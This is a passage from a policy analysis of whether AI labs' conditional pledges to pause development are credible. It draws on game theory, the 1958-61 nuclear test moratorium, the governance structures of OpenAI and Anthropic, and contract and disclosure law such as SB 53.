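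In the third scenario, a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This is close to what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. It may well improve safety, but it does not assure rivals that Anthropic would pause.

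Appendix A does not require a delay when Anthropic lacks evidence, or when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation that most resembles a race. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. The second scenario becomes less likely with each additional competitor. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each of four rivals, it would have such evidence about all four only 41% of the time.

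The first scenario would usually produce a short delay. Suppose Anthropic led by four months and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals continued at the same speed, it would be free to resume after two months. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei has said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

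However, this scenario could matter a great deal to rivals that were thinking of pausing together. If they all stopped before building a highly capable model, Anthropic would have clear evidence that it was ahead. It would then have to delay until it could argue that catastrophic risk was contained, and its lead would last while the others stayed paused. This is the closest the policy comes to an assurance. But Anthropic would judge its own safety argument, and if it found the argument strong enough, it could continue and extend its lead.

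### Conditions that release a lab

METR's suggested escape clause would let a developer continue if others posed an unacceptable risk and it had run out of other remedies. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky proposed a shorter version, which would let a lab stop following its commitments if someone who was not following them was close to building more capable models. Karnofsky's version requires a lab only to estimate a rival's progress. METR's also requires it to assess the danger and show that it tried something else first, so METR's would be harder to use as an excuse.

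Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

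OpenAI's clause has a better trigger than Karnofsky's in one respect, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether that company's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI also reserves a right to loosen its requirements, but not to ignore them. Loosening them could still affect a pause in a similar way to ignoring them, since a lab that needs weaker safeguards will have them ready sooner.

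OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that this followed the summer's security breach and signs that a new model, Astra, was near the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which a company might want to reduce if its competitors avoided it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and still linked to the April 2025 update as the company's framework. A competitor can treat the 2025 clause as OpenAI's last known position, but has to allow for the possibility that the rewrite will change it.

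### A promise that many labs made together

The Seoul commitments make no exception for what rivals do. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

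Signing together partly solved the problem of who goes first. No company had to accept a restriction that its main rivals had refused, and all of the original signatories had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. But the companies made no specific promises to one another. Each chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and one company's failure did not change what the others had committed to do. By early 2026 only twelve of the twenty had published a framework, and the commitments, which were voluntary, included no penalty for the other eight.

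Anthropic's promise in Seoul applied whatever other companies did, which is also hard to reconcile with its later refusal to commit to industry-wide safety standards on its own. Anthropic could reply that it chose its own thresholds and could revise them, but then a rival would learn very little from the promise. If a company can decide which risks count as intolerable after seeing what its competitors are doing, its pledge depends on them even though the text never mentions them.

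### Whether a lab has used its clause

There is no public record of a company invoking any of these clauses. For the Preparedness Framework, this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not done so, because it promised to acknowledge any adjustment. The company tightened its safeguards in 2026, but not in response to rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the breach and to Astra's abilities.

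Silence is less informative in the charter's case because OpenAI never said who would decide whether a rival had reached even odds of success, or whether it would publish that estimate. It could have considered the question many times and always concluded that the condition was not met.

Appendix A may be the closest to being triggered. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. The filing suggests that a highly capable model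 could be imminent. The first scenario would bind Anthropic only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and the second only if it had strong evidence that every competitor that would soon have one was careful.

Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He did not present the delay as required by Appendix A, which allows Anthropic to take such precautions at any time. The appendix also does not require Anthropic to announce that a scenario applies. A rival therefore could not tell from the delay whether Anthropic would do the same in similar circumstances.

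### When each lab waits for the other

Suppose two labs each promise to pause if confident that the other has paused. If both are pausing, each sees that its condition is met. The pause is then stable, because a reciprocating lab has no reason to leave it and an opportunistic one will stay as long as *c*, the penalty for breaking its promise, is more than 1.

If both labs are racing, however, each sees that its condition is not met, so neither is breaking its promise. A lab that paused alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to −2, so mutual racing is also stable. Raising the penalty does not change this, because the penalty never applies. Two sincere labs could race indefinitely, each truthfully saying that it was waiting for the other.

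Under an unconditional promise, the penalty would apply whenever a lab raced, regardless of what its rival did, so each lab would get 1 − *c* if both raced. If *c* were more than 3, each would prefer to pause even if the other kept racing, so mutual racing would no longer be stable. But few labs would accept such a promise, because a lab whose rival had not signed it could be left pausing alone.

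One lab could break the deadlock by going first for a short time. Suppose it pauses for the first tenth of the contest, then keeps pausing if its rival has joined and otherwise returns to racing. Pausing alone for that tenth gives it −0.2. If the rival then joins, the lab earns 2.7 over the rest of the contest, for a total of 2.5. If the rival doesn't, it earns 0.9, for a total of 0.7. Racing throughout would have given it 1, so going first is worthwhile if the rival is at least 17% likely to follow. If the lab had to make a single, irreversible choice, it would need to be 75% confident.

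The trial has to be short, though. If the lab had to wait for a quarter of the contest, the trial would be worthwhile only if the rival were at least 50% likely to follow. Beyond 40% of the contest, it would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to follow. The calculation also assumes that the lab can resume at full speed and that its rival can see that it has stopped. Neither lab's pledge requires it to take this risk, since each promised to pause only after the other had.

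The labs could instead agree on a starting date. They would need to change the wording of their pledges, because neither would have paused yet. Each might promise to stop on March 1 if the other has signed the same promise, and to stay paused only while inspections confirm that both have stopped. The risk would then be limited to the time before the first inspection. But negotiating a date could create legal trouble. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.

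A trusted certifier would reduce the risk further. Each lab could tell the certifier privately that it was ready to pause, and the certifier would announce a pause only after hearing from both. Neither lab would have to tell its rival that it was willing to stop, or hold back alone while it waited for an answer. The certifier would also apply one standard of evidence. Without a certifier, two labs might each demand 90% confidence but reach only 80%, and both would keep racing even though both wanted to stop.

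Anthropic seems to accept this point. It thinks third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, because developers may disagree about what a good one looks like. Labs could also examine each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Such tests could supply some of the evidence about rivals' precautions that Appendix A requires. They would be less useful for showing that a rival had stopped training, since a lab can hand over one model for testing while it trains another.

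OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Under a common rule, each lab would at least know what its rivals were supposed to do. But OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it, so labs do not yet have a date or a condition to act on.

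### How an escape clause can strengthen or weaken a pledge

An escape clause can make a pledge more believable by removing the requirement that the lab is most likely to break. Suppose the penalty for breaking a pledge is 2. If the pledge is unconditional and the rival races, the lab gets −2 by pausing and 1 by racing, before the penalty. Racing gains it 3, so the penalty will not stop it. If the rival pauses, even an opportunistic lab gains only 1 by racing, and the same penalty is enough. A clause that releases the lab when its rival races therefore removes only the part of the pledge that the penalty could not enforce. A rival considering a joint pause loses nothing, because it only needs to know what the lab will do if the rival pauses.

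The clause also gives an opportunistic rival a reason to pause. Such a rival would get 4 by racing against a lab that never stopped pausing, and 3 by pausing too. If the lab instead resumes when it discovers the breach, the rival gets 4 until then and 1 afterwards. When discovery takes a fraction *f* of the contest, racing is worth 1 + 3*f*, so the rival does better by pausing if *f* is below two-thirds.

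An escape clause written into a pledge may also help the pledge survive. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If Anthropic had put that condition in the promise itself, it might have been able to suspend the promise while rivals raced, then restore it later. Rivals would also have understood better what Anthropic was offering.

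The clause is risky because another lab can trigger it. Suppose two labs each devote 20% of their computing power to safeguards, while a careless outsider devotes 5%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first lab might cut its share to 10% and remain more protective than the outsider. The second could then point to two less protective competitors and cut its share to 8%. OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent this, but each lab would judge its own cut, and each cut might look small. An opportunistic lab could also release a poorly protected model to weaken its rivals' commitments.

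False alarms are also a problem. Suppose an outsider is racing in 10% of cases, and a lab that judges this for itself would wrongly claim so in another 30%. Its rival can tell when no outsider is racing, which is 90% of the time. The lab pauses in only two-thirds of those cases, but a reciprocating rival needs it to pause in three-quarters. If the labs instead used a condition that both could check, such as the release of a model above a certain test score, the rival would know when the clause applied and could plan accordingly. They could also agree that the clause only suspends the pledge, so that one incident would not end it permanently.

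### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made similar conditional pledges about nuclear tests. The Soviet Union stopped first, in March 1958, but reserved the right to resume if the others continued. They did, and it resumed testing that autumn. The United States and Britain then offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. President Dwight Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he chose not to resume testing, and all three countries stopped.

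In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test nuclear weapons again unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower made a weaker promise on December 29, when he said the United States would consider itself free to resume testing after the end of the year but would announce it first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all went another twenty months without testing a weapon, although neither side had a treaty or a right to inspect the other.

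France had made no such promise. It tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Since France was an American ally, the Soviet government could argue that the Western powers had resumed testing. It protested but did not resume its own tests for a year and a half. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, it announced that it would resume, and cited the French tests among its reasons. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev had told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision in July.

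The French tests therefore look more like an excuse than the cause of the Soviet decision. They had arguably met the Soviet condition for resuming tests since early 1960, but the Soviet Union did not act on it until it wanted to test. The moratorium still lasted almost three years, longer than any AI lab has yet paused, but large nuclear explosions are far easier to detect from abroad than training runs. The Soviet Union had also been able to prepare in secret. It began testing on September 1, 1961, and exploded dozens of devices that autumn. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but did not begin a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that his country had learned never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

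## Boards with the power to stop: OpenAI and Anthropic

Each government in the test moratorium decided for itself whether to resume testing. A lab that decides for itself whether its pledge still applies has the same freedom, and it makes that decision when it most wants to continue. One remedy is to give the decision to people who gain nothing from continuing. If directors own no shares, the gain from racing, *g*, may be close to zero for them even when it is enormous for the company.

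For a board to stop a lab, it has to learn that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to vote to stop, and the company has to obey. If each step has an independent 90% chance of happening, all three happen about 73% of the time. That is slightly too low for a rival that will reciprocate only if the chance is at least 75%. Getting a company to obey can be hard. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days.

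### The paper that annoyed OpenAI's chief executive

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's six directors were Altman, two other senior OpenAI figures and three outsiders, including Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, on how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI. The paper applies Quek's four kinds of cost to military AI, governments' promises about democratic values, and the release of language models.

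The last of these case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a frank account of GPT-4's risks, but according to the study, its earlier release of ChatGPT had drowned out the message by pushing competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. The study treated this delay as an instalment cost that showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

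A delay, unlike a donation, is harder on a lab that wants speed than on one willing to wait, so it can help rivals tell the two apart. But Anthropic delayed only Claude's release and could keep improving the model in the meantime. "Decoding Intentions" also warned that companies may think about such sacrifices differently from governments, so a competitor might not have interpreted the delay as the paper did.

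According to press reports, Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticized OpenAI and praised a competitor, and told colleagues that criticism from a director was damaging while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Senior figures at OpenAI then discussed whether she should leave the board. The paper was only one source of conflict between Altman and the directors, but the dispute shows that an independent director can put her seat at risk by criticizing the company in public, even though such criticism is evidence that she would stand up to it.

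### How staff and Microsoft reversed the board

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had no seat on the board and almost no warning. Three days later, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept, according to Fortune (2026). The following day, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

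The directors had the legal right to act as they did, but their staff could leave together and Microsoft could hire them immediately. If that had happened, the board would have kept control of a company with hardly anyone in it, while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, which had no comparable board. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

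The board's reasons for acting are still disputed. Fortune reports that safety concerns were among them, while *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Either way, the board had not ordered a pause. Staff were defending a popular leader against directors who barely explained themselves, and they might have accepted a halt that came with published test results or one that Altman supported. But a rival needs the board most when the chief executive wants to continue, and a board that cannot replace its chief executive has little power over one who refuses to stop.

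The threat of a staff walkout can prevent a pause even if no one leaves. Suppose a rival has paused, and a board with the preferences of a reciprocating lab is deciding whether to do the same. Its payoff is 3 if it orders a pause and the staff stay, but −2 if they leave for a third developer that is still racing, the same as if it had paused alone. Its payoff is 2 if it lets the company race. If *q* is the probability that the staff stay, the expected payoff from pausing is 5*q* − 2, so the board should order a pause only if *q* is at least 80%. A board that remembers 2023 may never order a pause, and its rivals would not know that it had considered one.

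Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 and left its social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever. A critic of the arrangement complained that the directors could do what they liked and "couldn't easily be removed". A rival relying on a lab's pause would want directors who are that hard to remove. But in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the directors' objections, without needing to remove them.

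### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the reorganization, on conditions that OpenAI accepted.

The California memorandum confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to Stokel-Walker. It also says that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

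A competitor has two reasons to find the committee's power reassuring. OpenAI accepted it in a document addressed to a state official, which would be harder for the company to rewrite than an internal policy. The committee also does not have to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so management cannot defeat it by arguing over test scores. But the committee has no duty to use this power, and a competitor may not know what would lead it to stop a release.

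The power also covers releases but not training, so OpenAI could keep using a blocked model internally. To stop training against management's wishes, the foundation might have to replace the company's directors and rely on the new ones to give the order. That would take longer than blocking a release and look much more like the board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023.

Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed the risks. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Both are well equipped to understand a worrying test result.

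Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation owns 26% of the business. If racing added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, the foundation would have $26 billion more for its charitable work. Its directors could sincerely see that as a reason to continue, even if none of them personally profited.

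### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which helps with a pause mainly by permitting directors to choose one. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the usual rule with Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests, so they can defend either a costly pause or carrying on. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

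Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence its directors' priorities. The trustees hold special Class T shares that let them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect was to rise gradually. That number reached four of seven in February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

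The trustees cannot order a pause. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can elect or remove directors, who can order a pause. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board supervises management, so it could presumably step in anyway, but someone would have to bring the matter to it.

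If the three directors whom the Trust does not elect all oppose a pause, it can pass only if all four of the Trust's directors vote for it. If each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, there is only a 66% chance that all four will. The Trust could replace a director who disagreed, but that takes time.

Keeping the seats filled matters too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three Trust directors and three others. Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he and the other two non-Trust directors could have blocked a pause that all three Trust directors wanted.

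The board also has to approve changes to the RSP, and in February it let Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause. Independent directors make a pledge harder to break only if they want to keep it when management doesn't.

### Who can overrule the Trust

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. This was still unclear shortly before the share offering, when loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let stockholders override the trustees and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's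 *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also called the Trust opaque and said that it could block major decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

The offering in November 2026 left the Trust with its four seats but gave more power to Anthropic's seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The ordinary shares sold to the public carry the remaining 49.9%. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of the stock, in shares with no vote on general matters.

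Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees have a separate class of shares for this kind of limited vote. A rival therefore has to judge whether the founders and employees would let the Trust impose a pause. Both groups own stock. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so a founder who kept that promise would keep only $20 million of every $100 million gained by racing. But the rest would go to causes the founder cares about, so the gain might still matter a great deal.

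Because the founders control the general vote, outside investors can't easily punish Anthropic for pausing. But they also couldn't outvote the founders if Anthropic decided to race, and the Trust would then be the only check on the founders within the company's structure.

If a majority of the founders still involved cannot agree how to cast the Class F vote, it generally follows the vote of the ordinary shares, according to Popular AI. If one founder left and the other six split evenly over a pause, public investors would effectively decide any shareholder vote on it. Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

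Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The makeup of the board's safety and risk committee somewhat supports this view. Reuters lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at resisting commercial pressure, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI's committee has a more explicit power to stop a release and more technical knowledge near the top, while Anthropic's trustees have less financial interest in the outcome.

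| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | The chief executive; the foundation's safety committee, for releases | Management, or a majority of the board |
| Who can remove them | The foundation can remove any of the company's directors, and its own board controls the committee | The Trust can remove four directors, and the founders have most of the votes for the other three |
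| Who can overrule the overseers | The foundation's board can overrule its committee | The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| What a rival can observe | The terms agreed with the states and the names of directors | The share classes and the names of directors and trustees |
| What a rival cannot observe | What the committee sees, and what would make it act | How the directors would vote, and whether the Trust would replace them |

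### What employees lose in a pause

Neither structure removes the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Employees of AI labs are often paid partly in shares, and a pause would probably reduce the value of those shares. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and owns $3 million of stock would lose $1 million, or two years' salary, if a pause cut the share price by a third. A director with no shares would lose nothing. This difference makes directors more willing to pause and staff more likely to resist.

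The engineer can also leave for a lab that is still racing, which could offer new shares and a chance to continue the same work. If enough of the paused lab's researchers accepted, the pause would speed up its competitors. A joint pause reduces this problem, because the largest rivals would not be building new models either. But a developer outside the agreement could hire the people who left, which would raise *k*, the damage an outsider does to the value of a joint pause.

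A lab could prepare for a pause by paying staff more in cash or by buying back some of their shares. Anthropic's stock market listing may also help. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that going public can let employees sell equity they have earned. If the engineer had already sold $2 million of stock, the same fall in price would cost them about $333,000. Buying back shares is expensive, and a lab that intends to race has no reason to protect its staff from the effects of a pause, so a buyback could give rivals some evidence that the lab is willing to pause.

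Researchers also need something to do if training stops. A lab could give each of them a second role in advance, such as a place on a safety project. It could also promise early warning or long paid leave. Some people doubt that a large company could move so many staff within days. Others point out that software companies reorganize often, and that the engineers who keep servers running could carry on much as before. Most of the disruption would fall on the relatively small group who train new models, who are also the people competitors would most like to hire.

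### A conditional walk-out

Employees could also bring about a pause. Under a proposal from 2026, researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the leading labs promised the same. They could take leave, refuse any work except safety research, or walk out. The suggested labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A website would publish the number of signatories at each lab without naming the lab.

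The condition protects researchers from stopping alone, when they may lose their jobs and achieve nothing. But because signers risk little until the pledge reaches its target, some might sign without intending to stop. The risks for those who did stop would vary widely. A foreign researcher in the United States who lost a job would typically have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and researchers in China might attract the government's attention. Organizers would also have to confirm that signatories worked at these labs without letting their employers find out who had signed.

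OpenAI's staff took much less risk when they threatened to quit in 2023 than staff would by walking out to enforce a pause, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. No competitor has a similar reason to hire people who refuse to build more capable models. A walkout also becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because a lab with enough computing power could continue with fewer people.

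A competitor deciding whether to believe a particular lab would find a narrower promise more useful, such as a public pledge by the lab's own researchers to stop work if management broke its promise to pause. This would raise *c*, the penalty for a breach, and unlike customers or investors, the researchers could slow work on the model that the lab had broken its promise to build. Their pledge would also have to cover the lab openly rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

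## Contracts, disclosure law and antitrust

Directors and researchers can change their minds about a pause, and a rival cannot stop them. A contract would let an outsider ask a court to enforce the pause even after the lab's board had voted to end it. Some states have also begun to require labs to follow the safety policies they publish. But a contract between competitors to stop building models might violate antitrust law.

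### What a binding pause contract needs

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was not a contract. Nobody gave the company anything in return for it, and the board could change it at will. Courts generally won't enforce a promise that the promisor can escape whenever it likes, which lawyers call an illusory promise. A lab that wanted to bind itself would have to give up its right to revise the pledge alone, perhaps by agreeing that any change needs the other party's signature.

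Anyone enforcing a pause contract also needs standing, the legal right to sue. Normally only the signers and those they meant to benefit have it. If a lab signed a pause contract with a university, a competitor that paused in reliance on that contract could not enforce it unless the contract gave the competitor that right.

A contract to pause needs a trigger definite enough for a judge to apply. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a model had become too dangerous, but they would have much less to argue about if the contract banned training runs above a stated size until a stated date. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the frontier AI law usually called SB 53, already uses a size threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

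Finally, the contract needs a remedy strong enough to deter a breach. Damages normally cover the injured party's loss, and a judge would struggle to calculate what a lab had lost by pausing while its partner kept going. The two sides can fix a sum in advance, but American courts treat a sum far out of proportion to the expected harm as a penalty and do not enforce it. A judge can also order the partner to stop, and an order granted within weeks might save most of the pause. Damages awarded three years later would come long after the partner had used its lead.

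### Who should hold the promise

The rule against penalties makes a rival the better counterparty. In the two-lab game, a lab left pausing alone loses 5, while an opportunistic partner gains 1 by racing. The labs could set damages at 4, well above the gain from cheating, and still defend the sum as a fair estimate of the harm. If a lab made the same promise to a university, the university would lose nothing measurable when the lab broke it, so a court might well refuse to award it 4. The university might also release the lab for a small fee, as in Schelling's house bet, unless its founding rules forbade this.

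Several labs can also sign the same terms with a neutral body without dealing with one another, and they can show it evidence that they would not show a competitor.

With escrow, the lab deposits money with an agent at the outset. The agent returns it when the pledge ends, or pays it to someone else if a named inspector reports a breach. That recipient can collect without winning a lawsuit, and a lab that disputes the inspector's finding has to sue to get its money back. A judge who thought the forfeit excessive could still rule it a penalty.

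| | Contract with a rival | Contract with a neutral body | Money in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on a breach | The rival sues | The neutral body sues | The agent pays out after an inspector's report |
| Loss that justifies a large payment | The rival's loss from pausing alone | Little or none | Depends on who receives the money |
| Main weakness | Antitrust law | Small damages and cheap waivers | A large sum tied up for years |

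No lab is publicly known to have signed any of these. Researchers have proposed a version of the second, in which each lab signs with a shared auditor. Patell and Guest discussed escrow as a device for governments. The closest existing agreement is OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, who can go to court, but it doesn't oblige anyone to halt a release.

### How large a forfeit would have to be

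A hypothetical lab with annual revenue of $500 million, the level above which SB 53's main duties apply, has promised to pause for six months. If it secretly continued, it would have a better model to sell, which would raise its revenue for those six months by 40%, or $100 million. It would keep $50 million of that after paying for computing power and staff. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it, the forfeit must exceed $62.5 million, an eighth of its annual revenue, to make cheating unprofitable on average. A company with revenue of $20 billion and the same proportions would have to put up more than $2.5 billion.

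The required forfeit rises quickly if an early lead lasts. Suppose the better model also wins customers who add $30 million to profit in each of the next five years. The gain from cheating is then $200 million, and the forfeit has to exceed $250 million, or half a year's revenue.

Escrow is expensive even for a lab that keeps its promise. If the lab could earn 10% a year by investing $62.5 million in its own business but earns 4% in escrow, it gives up $3.75 million a year. A bond might be cheaper. The lab would pay an insurer only a yearly premium unless it broke its promise, in which case the insurer would pay the forfeit and then recover the money from the lab.

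### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, and how they manage the risk from models used internally. The law doesn't require a promise to pause, but the state can sue a lab that puts one in its framework and then breaks it.

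The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A rival that paused because it trusted the framework has no claim. In the example above, a lab with an 80% chance of paying one maximum fine would expect to lose $800,000 for a gain of $50 million. To outweigh that gain, the state would need to seek the maximum for at least 63 violations. The statute has no rule for counting violations in a breach that lasts for months.

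SB 53 may do more to expose a breach than to punish it. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the lab may not retaliate. The largest developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Rivals can't read them because the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

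A lab can still rewrite its framework under SB 53. After a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and nobody has to approve either. On a literal reading, a lab could change its framework on March 1, begin the training run it had promised not to begin, and tell the public on March 30. Anthropic has made a stricter promise, to publish changes to its RSP by the day they take effect. The law also leaves "material modification" undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). SB 53 therefore deters labs from secretly breaking a pledge much more than from openly rewriting it.

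This is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check their claims. Such a law can succeed even if labs revise their frameworks often, provided they explain why. But it offers little to a competitor looking for a fixed promise, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

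New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

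The largest difference may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking power for New York's Department of Financial Services. If that power covers changes to labs' frameworks, the department could require notice before a change takes effect, which would help a rival that needs months to restart a training run. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

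### Complaints and lawsuits against OpenAI

SB 53 faced an early test after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level and that the company had not applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report released with the model.

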